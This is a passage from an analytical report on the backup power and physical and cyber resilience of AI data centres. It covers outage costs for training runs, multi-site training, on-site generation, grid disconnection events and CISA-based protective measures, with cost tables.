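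That rule is sensible against sabotage because a copper winding cannot receive a hidden command. But China could still refuse to ship windings during a war. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity* (2026) addresses this problem by offering money for domestic manufacturing. That will help a damaged site only after the new production lines are running.

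## How much backup power do AI data centres have?

Some AI data centres have very little backup power. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a large site near Atlanta, the second of its Fairwater AI data centres. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, the company went without on-site generators, UPS units and dual-corded distribution (two separate power feeds to each machine) for the site's GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. It relies instead on the local grid, and chose the location partly because that grid is reliable.

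The announcement covers only the GPUs. Microsoft did not say whether storage and network equipment have backup, though it would be odd to leave the machines that hold the checkpoints unprotected. The site also has some energy storage, but Microsoft describes it as a way to smooth swings in demand.

Microsoft wants much higher reliability at a planned 2.67-gigawatt campus in West Texas. Malik (2026), in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports that it requires 99.999%, or about five minutes of downtime a year. The developers allowed extra engineering time to meet that target, so power will arrive in 2028 instead of 2027. By contrast, a person involved in financing data centres told Malik that some have uptime closer to 80%, which would mean 73 days a year offline. That figure comes from one unnamed source, but it suggests that reliability varies widely.

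### What a power cut costs a training run

Whether leaving out backup power is reckless depends on what the computers are doing. If the power fails, a training run loses the time taken by the outage and the restart, plus any work done since its last checkpoint.

Failures happen on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the expected loss of work is half the checkpoint interval, as *GoCkpt* (2025) explains. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports roughly this loss in one stage of a run on 504 GPUs. The interval was 2.2 hours, which predicts a loss of 1.1 hours, and the 23 jobs that ended abnormally lost 0.98 hours on average.

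Saving more often reduces the loss but takes time away from training. If a save takes δ and failures come M apart on average, then saving every T costs a share of the time equal to about

δ/T + T/(2M).

The first term is the time spent saving and the second is the work lost to failures. Their sum is smallest when T = √(2δM). The 504-GPU run had a failure every 56.2 hours. If a save took 10 seconds (an invented number), the best interval between saves would be about 33 minutes.

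Larger runs fail more often, so they have to save more often. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a run on that many GPUs at Meta has a failure every 18 minutes. With the same 10-second save, the best interval between saves falls to about two and a half minutes, so a power cut would destroy only a minute or so of work.

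The restart takes longer. At nearly 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues needed up to 10 minutes to restart a conventional run after a fault, partly because the chips took about 200 seconds to re-establish their connections. Recovering from a power cut would probably take longer, since staff would also have to bring back the cooling and the network.

*Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the Atlanta site cost $24.1 billion to build, for computers that draw 636 MW. If the site loses that value evenly over five years, it costs its owners about $13.2 million a day, or $550,000 an hour, whether or not it is running. The table's allowance of one hour for the restart and the repeated work together is also an invented number.

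| Length of outage | Training time lost | Value of the idle site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 hour | $0.6 million |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | $1.1 million |
| 1 day | 25 hours | $13.8 million |
| 27 days, as at Metcalf | 27 days | $357 million |
| 6 months | 6 months | $2.4 billion |

Restarting accounts for nearly all of the loss from a very short outage. During a long outage, the checkpoint saves the work already done, but the machines still sit idle.

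These figures are slightly too high because they leave out the money saved on electricity that the site doesn't use. They also leave out the company's losses from finishing its model late, which could be worth far more than the hardware in a race between companies or countries.

### Is it sensible to go without backup?

The Atlanta site has enough protection against accidental outages. Microsoft says it can achieve "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning 99.99% availability for the price of 99.9%. That allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. Under the assumptions above, a single outage of that length would cost about $1 million, while ten outages of about five minutes each would cost $6 million because the training run would have to restart ten times. Over five years, the total would be between $5 million and $30 million.

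Lawrence writes that full emergency power for a campus above 100 MW often costs tens of millions of dollars to install. Atlanta is six times that size, so backup for the whole site would almost certainly cost more. Leaving it out also removes equipment that fails fairly often, and leaves no UPS batteries beside the GPUs that could catch fire, as batteries did in Daejeon. Without full backup, Microsoft could also open the site sooner.

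The argument for relying on the grid alone is weaker against an attacker. The 99.99% availability figure reflects how often lightning and worn parts interrupt the supply, not how often someone will try to cut it. Operators who rely on the grid alone are assuming that nobody will deliberately cut their supply, or that the utility could restore it quickly.

An attack that only interrupted the power supply would achieve little. A state that cut power to a training site for a day would cost the owner about $14 million and delay the model by 25 hours. Damage that takes months to repair would be more serious, and it is not obvious that generators would solve that problem.

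Suppose that backup for the whole Atlanta site cost $300 million (an invented number). Counting only the cost of idle hardware, it would pay for itself over five years if it prevented 23 days of outage or had at least a 12% chance of preventing a six-month outage. If the attacker had a 50% chance of disabling the generators too, the chance of an attack that causes a six-month outage would have to be about 25% for the backup to break even.

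The generators would also need fuel for those six months. A diesel generator burns very roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so 636 MW would take about 3.8 million litres a day, or around a hundred road tankers. Diesel generators can power a site of this size through an outage of a day or a week, but hardly until a new transformer arrives. A site without them therefore gives up less security than it first appears, though it loses a temporary supply that could keep part of the site running during the wait.

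In his February 2026 assessment for the Uptime Institute, Lawrence expects few builders to follow Microsoft's example, although he grants that the race between AI companies has encouraged the idea that training sites can do without emergency power. He points out that the computers cost so much more than their power supply that any outage is expensive. In early 2024 Applied Digital, then mainly a host for cryptocurrency mining, lost more than $60 million of production in long outages at data centres without redundant power.

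He also expects most buildings to handle a mix of work over their lifetime, and most customers to keep demanding strong guarantees. His article is an opinion piece from a company whose business is resilience, so some bias is likely. Still, Microsoft's demand for 99.999% availability in Texas fits his prediction better than the Atlanta design does.

### Inference has less time but more places to go

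An inference service has no equivalent of a checkpoint, and most requests that users would have sent during an outage are permanently lost. A site without a UPS can't keep running through a power fault that lasts only a few seconds.

Inference is easier to move, however, because any site with a copy of the model and enough spare chips can answer the next request. Spare chips are expensive, and Lawrence also points to the growing need for customised hardware, which narrows the choice of machines that could take over the work.

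One possible reserve is a training cluster. For example, a company might have four 250 MW inference sites and a 500 MW training site elsewhere, all with compatible chips. If it lost one inference site, it could pause half of the training and serve the displaced users from the training site. This would provide redundancy for urgent work without paying for idle machines, though training would slow down until the lost site was repaired. Microsoft says its Fairwater sites can switch between kinds of AI work in roughly this way, but has not said how quickly they could do so in an emergency.

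### Can a training run survive the loss of a site?

Lawrence's judgement that spreading a training run across sites for resilience is a "non-starter" seems to conflict with what Microsoft is building. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fibre network that lets the two Fairwater sites, in different states, work on the same training job. The company built them far apart because it could not get enough land and power in one place.

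But joining two sites for extra capacity does not make either one a backup for the other. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* explains data parallelism, the usual way to divide a training run. Each site processes part of a batch of training data, and the sites then combine their results before updating the model. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several neighbouring buildings. If each step needs results from every site before the next can begin, the whole run stops when one site loses power.

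In that arrangement, a second site makes the run more fragile. If each site is down for 53 minutes a year, at separate times, the run stops for 106 minutes. The run also depends on the cable between the sites. Mark Russinovich, Microsoft Azure's chief technology officer, similarly says of speed that one slow part leaves all the other GPUs waiting. Microsoft's two articles don't say whether a run could continue in Wisconsin if Atlanta lost power.

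Salpekar and colleagues at Meta address that problem by dividing the GPUs into several replicas, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its replica stops. The others keep training, and the repaired replica fetches the current state from them and rejoins. For a run of about 100,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

Meta's researchers measured the recovery time on 98,000 GPUs, but judged the effect on model quality from a much smaller test with 256. Meta puts the replicas in different but nearby buildings, because signals take about 30 times as long to pass between buildings as within a rack. This protects a run from a fault in one building's power supply, but helps much less if the buildings lose a shared grid connection.

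Greater distances require the sites to communicate less. In Google's DiLoCo method, each group of chips trains alone for a while and then sends a summary of what has changed. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which the groups don't have to wait for one another. A central program called the syncer collects updates from whichever groups are available, merges them and sends the result back. If a group drops out, the syncer merges updates without it until it returns.

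Google tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so some part of the system failed more than once a minute. With eight groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could also shrink and regrow around failures. The resulting models scored about the same. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports that Google used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) across four American regions, over links of ordinary speed.

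This is strong evidence that long-distance training works, but weaker evidence about attacks. Google chose the chip failures at random, as a reliability engineer would for generators, though it also tested the loss of whole groups. All the groups share the syncer, so an operator who wanted protection from an attack would need copies of it in more than one place. The model was also small, with 12 billion parameters, whereas Salpekar and colleagues designed their system for models that use between 70 and 900 billion at a time.

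*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (October 2026) describes something closer to the loss of a site. During a training run across three supercomputers, a site dropped out four times. The run continued each time without losing any training data or using any twice. But the finished model was clearly worse than one trained in a single place. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2. The paper concludes that training across sites is for now "operational rather than competitive". However, the experiment used only one small model, and Google's results suggest that the gap isn't inevitable.

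So "non-starter" was too strong a term by late 2026. Companies can train across distant sites, and experimental systems keep training when a site goes offline. But there is no public example of a leading model whose training survived the loss of a whole data centre.

Splitting a training run across sites could greatly shorten the delay caused by an outage. If a 90-day run is spread equally over four sites and one loses power for six months from day 30, the remaining 60 days of work take 80 days at three-quarters speed, so the model is 20 days late. If the whole run were at the site that failed, the model would be six months late. This redundancy is almost free, because all four sites do useful work until one fails, but each site must be large enough to hold a complete copy of the model.

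### Sites that make their own electricity

Other AI companies have taken the opposite approach to Atlanta's and built power stations, mainly for speed. Song and colleagues report that a data centre typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, while the grid work takes five to ten years. Companies that don't want to wait install gas turbines or gas-fuelled piston engines, usually with batteries. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which has gas turbines, is a well-known example.

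These machines run all the time as the site's normal supply. Lawrence argues that adding one more turbine for redundancy (an N+1 arrangement) costs less than a full set of diesel generators that mostly stand idle, and that the owner can sometimes sell the spare output to the grid.

On-site turbines give more protection against an attacker if the site also has a grid connection. The attacker then has to disable two supplies that share fairly little, which is about the best kind of redundancy available. Without the grid, the site relies on a handful of turbines, probably all of the same model, instead of hundreds of power stations. A spare turbine covers for one that breaks down or needs maintenance, but it helps much less if a single flaw or attack affects them all.

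On-site generation also brings dependencies that a site with ordinary backup doesn't have:

- Gas usually arrives by pipeline as the site burns it. A diesel site has at least some hours of fuel in its own tanks, but a gas site may have none.
- A control system has to match the turbines and batteries to the computers' demand from second to second. Every unit depends on it, so the duplication of the turbines does not extend to their controls.
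- A large turbine can take even longer to replace than a large transformer.

A second fuel or a large battery would ease the first problem. Some designers are replacing generators with batteries and software that reduces the computers' demand in an emergency. Lawrence gives the example of Verrus, a company that grew out of Google, and warns that some of the newer approaches may be less resilient.

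The grid is making more use of data centres' existing backup power. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Department of Energy told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that households could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An emergency order in October allowed large customers to be moved onto backup again if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). A utility also told Amazon that it would have to start taking the company's Mississippi data centres off the grid at peak times (The Information, *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*).

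Running data centres on their generators when the grid is short of power is a reasonable way to avoid blackouts, but it uses up redundancy. While a site is doing this, its only backup is that same grid. It also burns its emergency fuel while nearby sites do the same. An attacker willing to wait for a day when a site had no spare capacity could predict such days more easily, because heatwaves appear in the weather forecast.

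### Demand that wears out the equipment

AI training strains power equipment because the GPUs in a large run calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so the whole site's demand rises and falls. Shannon Miller, who runs the power company Mainspring Energy, told Malik that a gigawatt site's demand can fall by half and recover every few seconds. Another executive said demand can briefly jump to 50% above what the site's designers planned for.

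The heavy moving parts in a turbine or piston engine can't change speed or force as quickly as demand changes. Every jump in demand twists the shaft, and repeated twisting eventually cracks the metal. Malik interviewed more than three dozen power specialists, and several told her that cranks had broken off small gas engines at data centres. One said that turbines at Colossus had developed cracks and that batteries had been installed to reduce the strain. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, did not respond to her questions.

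Batteries then wear out instead, because each charge and discharge shortens their life a little, even when it is shallow. A swing every five seconds adds up to more than 17,000 a day. According to the Uptime Institute and others, some operators have had to replace such batteries after months or even weeks.

The swings threaten redundancy because they reach every machine on the site. The earlier calculations assumed that a spare generator is in good condition because faults in the others don't affect it. If four generators and their spare have all absorbed the same shocks for a year, they are likely to be worn in the same places, which raises β, the share of failures with a common cause. A battery that has been smoothing demand all day may also be half empty when the grid fails, so an operator can't count its full capacity as backup.

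Operators can reduce the swings in power demand at the source. Microsoft lists three ways to do this: software that gives the GPUs extra work during pauses, limits that the GPUs enforce on their own power use, and energy storage. The extra work wastes electricity on calculations nobody needs. Several of Malik's sources thought developers in a hurry were installing too little smoothing equipment.

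#### Could someone cause the swings on purpose?

If ordinary training can damage generators, a hostile customer might try to do so deliberately. In *Bit2Watt*, Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) studied whether someone renting GPUs in a shared data centre could disturb its power supply just by varying their workload. In simulations of a small local grid powered mostly by solar panels and similar sources, the supply became unstable when many GPUs acted in perfect step. Cloud companies' routine monitoring detected the problem poorly, while dedicated electrical sensors did much better.

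The physical test was far smaller, with six GPUs on a system of about 8 kilowatts. The workload distorted the current and put extra strain on the UPS, but these effects were much less severe than shutting down a site of hundreds of megawatts. The GPUs' own power supplies absorbed much of the fastest variation. The paper also simulates a local disturbance that spreads into a blackout across most of a continental grid. This simulation is best read as an extreme case because it depends on a long chain of assumptions about how the grid's protection would respond.

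Yu, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks*, simulated an attack on an AI site with its own solar power and batteries. The attacker could both drive up the computers' power demand and tamper with the solar inverters' settings. Neither method destabilised the site alone, but the two together could at certain times of day. In these simulations, keeping intruders out of the inverter controls would therefore have blocked the combined attack, whatever customers did with the computers.

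Nobody has publicly reported such an attack on a real site. Such attacks are mainly a concern for cloud providers that rent to strangers. At a site like Atlanta, where one or two companies probably use all of the GPUs, a hostile customer is unlikely, although an intruder who took over the training software might have similar control. Duplicating the power supply offers little protection, since both sets of equipment feed the same computers and are exposed to the same disturbance. Ji and colleagues recommend fast energy storage, electrical filters and closer monitoring of workloads.

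### When many sites leave the grid together

Backup power that works perfectly can still cause problems outside the data centre. The first clear warning came in July 2024, when a series of voltage dips in Virginia caused 60 data centres, with about 1,500 MW of demand, to drop off the grid (Data Center Dynamics, *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*).

The voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal during each dip. NERC found that controls that count such dips typically switch a site to backup power after three within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and most of the lost demand disconnected at that moment.

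A grid has to match supply to demand continuously, so a sudden loss of demand disrupts it much as the sudden loss of a power station does, but in the opposite direction. Frequency rose, and voltage reached 7% above normal, so operators had to switch off equipment to lower the voltage. NERC judged that neither rise was dangerous. It was more concerned about what would happen as data centres grew, and about the risk of them all reconnecting at once.

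A similar event in February 2025 again involved about 1,500 MW, but the one on 22 July 2026 involved about 3,800 MW. According to PJM, this time about 2,970 MW disconnected first, which raised the voltage, and the high voltage then caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. (The two add up to slightly more than the total because all of the figures are approximate.) The event began when a conductor pulled loose on one line, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports that PJM had the system back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centres reconnected within half an hour.

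Each site's decision to disconnect was reasonable by itself. But because so many owners had bought similar equipment and chosen similar settings, one loose wire caused dozens of supposedly separate data centres to disconnect in the same second. The second wave is more troubling because those sites were reacting to their neighbours' behaviour as well as to the fault.

A company that spreads its work over several buildings in northern Virginia should therefore expect them all to switch to backup power together. In 2024 and 2026 the grid stayed up, so operators could reconnect their buildings when they chose. If an attack brought the grid down, the buildings would all need diesel at once. Any building designed like the one in Atlanta would have stopped running as soon as the grid failed.

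## Which protective measures address attacks on backup power?

The most useful measures against an attacker stop a single action from disabling both the primary equipment and its spare. Many sensible precautions do not do this. For example, a better lock on the generator yard makes an attack harder, but someone who gets past it can still reach every generator. In the earlier formula, the lock lowers q, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but does not change c, the chance that one method works on all the units.

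The most detailed official advice is in CISA's *Resilient Power Best Practices for Critical Facilities and Sites* (2022), which covers critical sites from water plants to mobile phone networks. CISA considered that an attacker might cut the grid supply to an important site while a cyberattack keeps the backup from running. It grades sites on four levels. At Level 1, one backup source is enough. At Level 4, meant for the most critical government and military functions, a site has two independent grid supplies and two backup sources, which are placed in different parts of the site so that one attack is unlikely to damage both.

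Few costs have been published. CISA calls the measures for Levels 1 and 2 relatively inexpensive and thinks preventing a single short outage might cover their cost. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the American Security Project, recommends that the United States spend at least $2 billion more on cyber and physical defences for AI data centres by 2030, or 0.4% of the extra $500 billion it recommends for AI computing. The only source it cites for the $2 billion is a general guide to data-centre building costs, so the figure is little better than a guess.

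### Distance, walls and drones

Two sets of power equipment should stand far enough apart that a fire or explosion in one can't reach the other. Where space is short, a fire-resistant wall gives some of the same protection. At Daejeon, such a wall between the batteries and the servers would probably have saved many of the computers that burned, though staff might still have had to shut the site down.

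Separating the two sets of power equipment adds little to the cost of a new site with plenty of land. It is expensive at an old site, where crews have to move heavy equipment and lay new cable while the computers keep running. Anything the two sets still share also remains exposed. Engineers can look for shared parts by tracing both power paths from the grid connection to the racks and noting every room, trench, fuel tank and control panel that appears on both.

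Firefighters can also be a common cause of failure, as in the UAE, where they shut off a building's generators along with its normal supply. An operator can give each set of equipment its own shut-off switch and agree with the fire brigade beforehand which buildings can safely keep power while another burns.

Generators and transformers often stand outdoors, so an attacker may not need to enter the building. According to the American Security Project, protesters have already used homemade explosives against outdoor equipment such as generators. CISA recommends fences or a locked, shielded metal container, which also reduces the threat from drones and deliberate radio interference. It also advises owners to keep power equipment out of sight and its details off the internet.

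Shielding has to let cooling air through, and a barrier that stops bullets won't stop a large military drone. A big enough explosion can also destroy two shielded generator sets that stand side by side, so shielding works best combined with distance.

Operators can detect drones with radar, cameras, microphones or radio receivers. Detection may give staff a few minutes to take shelter, save a checkpoint and start moving users to another site, but it doesn't stop the drone. In the United States, federal law treats drones as aircraft and bans private radio jamming, so a company generally can't shoot one down or jam it. Even using a receiver to intercept a drone's signals may break surveillance law. Only certain public authorities can use force, and they would have to be nearby.

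Guards have the same weakness as locks, since one team usually protects the whole site. Operators are still hiring more of them. A vendor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* has seen "an incredible uptick" in inquiries about security services, and some sites have brought in robot dogs.

A spare transformer in a distant warehouse doesn't prevent an outage, but it passes the test because whatever destroys the equipment on site leaves the spare intact. The owner pays for the transformer, its storage and a transport plan. Spare controllers, which CISA wants sites at Levels 3 and 4 to stock, are easier to store because they are small enough to keep one set on site and another elsewhere. Staff should keep the spares disconnected from the network and loaded with software they have checked. Otherwise, an intruder could alter the spares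 along with the originals.

### Separate controls for each power path

CISA prefers backup-power controls with no connection to any outside network, an arrangement called an air gap. This keeps out most intruders, but malware from one infected laptop or memory stick could still reach both power paths if their controls share an internal network. Each path therefore needs its own network, passwords and maintenance computer.

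Suppose an intruder has a 20% chance of getting into any one control network. If both power paths share a network, the intruder has a 20% chance of controlling both paths. If each path has its own network and the two networks have nothing in common, the chance falls to 4%. If the same administrator's password opens both networks, the chance is still nearly 20%.

For decades operators restricted the links between their ordinary computer networks and their power controls. The Uptime Institute thinks many of them can no longer justify this, because they need live data on power, space and cooling to fit in denser AI equipment. A one-way link, which lets data out of the power controls but nothing back in, gives them most of what they need. For owners who want AI to analyse operational technology, America's National Security Agency (NSA) similarly advises sending the data out to a separate AI system.

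Simonovich and Beato recommend monitoring the power plant, backup, cooling and door-access systems together, because staff can then spot dangerous anomalies sooner than if they monitor each one separately. The controls for these systems can stay separate as long as the monitoring system can only read data from them. If it can also send commands, it becomes a new weakness that they all share.

CISA also advises against permanent remote connections for suppliers or employees. A supplier's technician can instead connect for one job while someone on site watches, and then disconnect. Repairs take longer, and some will require the technician to visit. If staff allow remote access to only one power path at a time, an attacker with a stolen supplier password can reach only half of the equipment.

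Buying the two paths' controllers from different suppliers costs more, but it makes an attacker prepare twice. Different products can still share components, and they can contain the same mistakes, as the student programmers' programs did. The American Security Project warns that power distribution units, cooling controllers and fire-suppression controls come from a small set of vendors whose supply chains are opaque. Putting the two paths on separate networks should come first, since two brands of controller give little protection if one password gives access to both.

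Some protective devices work without software. A fuse melts when the current is too high, and a mechanical trip stops an engine that runs too fast, whatever the controller commands. These devices don't keep the power on, but they stop the equipment before it breaks, which would be a large improvement over the kind of damage shown in the Aurora test. They usually cost little compared with a generator, but operators need to check whether theirs rely on software, because many modern protective relays are small computers.

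Operators can also get around compromised controls by running equipment manually, which restored power in Ukraine within hours. CISA recommends having a way to bypass the automatic transfer switch and its electronics by hand, supported by written instructions, ideally with photographs, and regular rehearsals. It also recommends having a manual means of starting the backup inside the secure area.

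Manual operation can prevent an interruption only if trained people are already on site when the UPS takes over. At a large site, a small crew can't quickly start and synchronise forty generators by hand, so it should know in advance which few to start first, probably those for cooling, data storage and communications.

### Suppliers, contractors and staff

At Levels 2 to 4, CISA advises against buying critical programmable equipment from companies with close ties to countries such as China, Russia or Iran. Buyers can't always tell who made a device, because another company may have put its own label on it. CISA allows an exception at Level 2 for power controls that connect to no other network, but generally not at Levels 3 and 4, because harmful code could already be inside the device.

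Private buyers can't avoid a supplier when there is no alternative, so IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that governments map the data-centre components now made in China and move those supply chains to more trusted places.

Checking origin doesn't pass the test by itself, because an attacker who breaks into a trusted supplier used by both paths may reach both. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) describes a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment to data centres. The intruders got into account, financial and banking data. Lee writes that the incident also affected a data centre's power, but describes no outage.

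Operators can limit the harm from a bad firmware update by installing it on one power path, running that path for several weeks, and only then updating the other. This costs almost nothing and works against both faulty and malicious updates. However, the second path keeps any known flaw that the update fixes for a few weeks longer, and the trial period won't catch code that an attacker has set to act much later.

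The same principle applies to people. If no contractor works on both paths, one dishonest technician can disable only half of the equipment. Small sites may struggle to find two qualified firms, and managers will be tempted to make exceptions in emergencies. If someone must work on both paths, a two-person rule helps. CISA recommends requiring two people to authorise the deletion of security logs and actions that could take down a critical network. An operator could extend the rule to physical work on the second path while the first is out of service.

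Suppose 100 people have access to both paths and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to sabotage them. There is a 9.5% chance that at least one is willing, but only a 0.5% chance that at least two are and could work as a pair. The two-person rule roughly doubles the labour for the jobs it covers. It is weaker against a state that sets out to recruit two people, and weaker still if the second person signs without checking the work, the habit Sagan warned about.

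The American Security Project reports that breaches by insiders are five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders. That ratio comes from a report on data breaches, so it may not hold for sabotage of power equipment.

### Getting the power back

CISA recommends testing generators every month under load, with the generators supplying real or simulated equipment instead of idling. For a data centre, the best test runs the generators at full load long enough to expose cooling and fuel problems. Simonovich and Beato also favour planned periods on backup power, partly so that the site and the grid operator can practise coordinating the switch. Tests mainly find accidental faults, although they can also reveal tampering that has already disabled a machine. Staff should test one power path at a time so that a failed test doesn't stop both.

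Generators' controls, fuel pumps and starting equipment need electricity. If any of it comes from the grid, the generators may not start in a real blackout, and a test with the grid still connected can miss this problem. Operators should therefore practise starting the generators with the grid disconnected. During the Texas blackout of 2021, many generators failed to start, commonly because the cold had disabled their starting batteries, and some data centres went down.

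Diesel was scarce in Texas too. According to CISA, many companies could get it only if they had a contract with a supplier that could bring it in from another state once the roads reopened. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, thieves hijacked fuel trucks, and some deliveries failed because the nozzles didn't fit. A useful contract therefore names a depot outside the region and a fallback in case the first supplier can't deliver. The two parties also test a delivery before an emergency.

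CISA suggests keeping about three days of fuel on site at Level 1, seven at Level 2 and thirty at Level 3. At a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, a 10 MW hall burns 60,000 litres a day and would need 1.8 million litres for thirty days. The Atlanta site would need about 114 million litres, which makes Level 3 unrealistic for the largest AI sites unless they can switch off most of their load. One contaminated delivery can also stop all the generators if staff fill every tank from it before testing a sample.

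For sites whose demand varies, CISA prefers several small generators to two large ones. In its example, a site needs 950 kilowatts at its peak and 200 at quiet times, and CISA considers three 500-kilowatt machines usually cheaper and more resilient than two of 1,000. The advantage depends on the load:

| | Three 500 kW generators | Two 1,000 kW generators |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shortfall at peak | 0.12% | 0.04% |
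| Chance of a shortfall at quiet times | 0.0008% | 0.04% |
| Units an attacker must disable at peak | 2 | 2 |
| Units an attacker must disable at quiet times | 3 | 2 |

The percentages assume that machines fail independently and that each has a 2% chance of failing. At peak load, the small generators are less reliable and no harder to attack. A training site runs close to its peak for weeks at a time, so it benefits from small generators only if it can quickly shed all but its essential load.

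Crews also need to talk to one another. CISA recommends at least two independent communication services at Level 1 and four at Level 4, such as mobile, landline, satellite and long-distance radio. The precaution is cheap, and the loss of telephones in Ukraine shows why it matters.

If none of this restores the site, its work has to continue elsewhere. Copying checkpoints to a distant region is cheap, since a checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters might take very roughly 15 terabytes, which costs a few hundred dollars a month to store. But a checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out, so each extra copy gives a thief another place to steal it. The distant store needs security as strong as the original site's, and different passwords, so that an intruder at one site can't delete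 both copies.

Spare computing capacity is far more expensive and often unavailable. The American Security Project puts available data-centre capacity at about 1%. An AI company that wants to keep its inference service running after losing a site will therefore usually have to reserve its own chips in another region, or arrange to pause training there to free up chips.

### Standards for AI data centres

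In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in response to the government's call for standards for high-security AI data centres. The draft covers the computing environment, meaning processors, storage, user access and management software. It leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the operational technology for power and cooling, the supply chain, and the personnel involved in operations. NIST plans to address these in a related project.

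The draft acknowledges that attacks on power and cooling controls can stop a service, and that a customer in a shared data centre might misuse power or heat. But it has no advice on generators, UPS units, fuel, or how quickly a site should recover from a power attack. Its advice on fault tolerance covers failed chips, disks and software. For example, if one machine fails partway through a training step, the others can redo just the lost calculations instead of returning to a checkpoint. This doesn't help when the whole site loses power, because it needs surviving machines.

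The draft's warning about baseboard management controllers does matter for power. These are small separate computers inside most servers that let administrators restart the machines or turn them off remotely. An intruder who controlled them across a site could stop the servers while both power paths were working, even if the operator had separated its power controls. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, recommends treating the network that connects these controllers as one of the most sensitive on the site, isolating it and monitoring it where possible.

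The foundation compared widely used security standards with the needs of a site that trains advanced models for a single owner. It found that the standards were not designed for AI training, and proposed adapting them instead of starting again. Its executive summary addresses power only through the general observation that physical equipment and operational technology need more protection when the adversary is a state. The summary then discusses emanations, the stray signals from which a spy might reconstruct data. None of the foundation's near-term recommendations concerns backup power.

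Both documents concentrate on theft and tampering, which is understandable, since power returns after a cut but a stolen model can't be recovered. Their similar emphasis is not independent evidence that power matters less, because Bennett Tomlinson, whom the American Security Project credits with the foundation's analysis, later co-wrote the NIST draft. Lee makes a similar choice, naming power as one of a data centre's five main components but giving it no layer of its own in a six-layer security framework.

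More guidance may be coming. NIST has included operational technology, power, construction and staff security among the topics for a workshop on AI data centres. It is also revising its general guide to operational technology and planned to publish a draft later in 2026. For now, an operator has to combine CISA's guide, which was not written for AI, with AI guidance that mostly leaves out power.

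### Which measures work against which threats?

The ratings below are rough judgements. "Strong" means the measure often prevents a long outage, and "some" means it helps only in certain cases.

| Measure | Accident | Intrusion through controls | Damage at one point | Simultaneous damage at several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another identical generator beside the others | Strong | Little | Little | Little |
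| Distance and fire walls between paths | Strong | None | Strong | Some |
| Shielding of outdoor equipment | Little | None | Some | Some |
| Drone detection | None | None | Little | Little |
| Separate control networks and passwords | Some | Strong | None | None |
| Protection that works without software | Strong | Strong | Little | Little |
| Practised manual operation | Strong | Strong | Some | Little |
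| Separate contractors, two-person rule | Some | Some | Some | Little |
| Full-load tests | Strong | Little | Little | Little |
| Fuel from outside the region | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Spares stored elsewhere | Some | Some | Strong | Some |
| Capacity in a distant region | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

Capacity in a distant region is the only measure rated strong in every column, and it is also the most expensive. The rating applies only if the distant site has separate controls and is beyond the attacker's reach, which was not true of Yandex's other sites.

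### Spending a limited budget

CISA's *Ten Steps of Resilient Power* (2024) acknowledges that owners often have to trade resilience against budget. Suppose the owner of the 10 MW hall has $7 million to spend. The hall has two power paths, each with a transformer and a main switchboard that can carry the whole load, but the paths are side by side and share a control network. Five generators provide backup. Staff have already taken the cheap steps, such as ending standing remote access and practising manual operation. All prices, probabilities and repair times below are invented.

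An attacker can choose between two methods. Damaging the place where the power paths are located together has a 25% chance of success and would close the hall for 180 days, an expected outage of 45 days. Breaking into the controls has a 30% chance of success and would close it for 20 days, an expected outage of 6 days. The attacker chooses the first method because its expected outage is longer.

| Measure | Cost | Accidental outage avoided over five years | Expected outage from an attack with only this measure |
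|---|---|---|---|
| More full-load tests and maintenance | $2 million | 2 hours | 45 days |
| Another generator and UPS unit | $5 million | 1.5 hours | 45 days |
| Distance and fire walls between paths | $4 million | 1 hour | 11 days |
| Spare transformer and switchboard elsewhere | $3 million | 0.5 hours | 10 days |
| Separate controls | $3 million | 0.4 hours | 45 days |

An owner worried only about accidents should buy the tests and then the extra generator and UPS unit, which together avoid 3.5 hours of outage. Neither would help against the attacker, because a generator can't supply the hall through wrecked switchboards.

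The distant spare ranks first among the measures against the attacker. It shortens the closure from 180 days to 40, so the expected outage falls from 45 days to 10. Separating the paths ranks second. The attacker then has to succeed twice, with a probability of 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, and the expected outage from physical damage falls to 2.5 days. Attacking the controls would then cause a longer expected outage, at 6 days.

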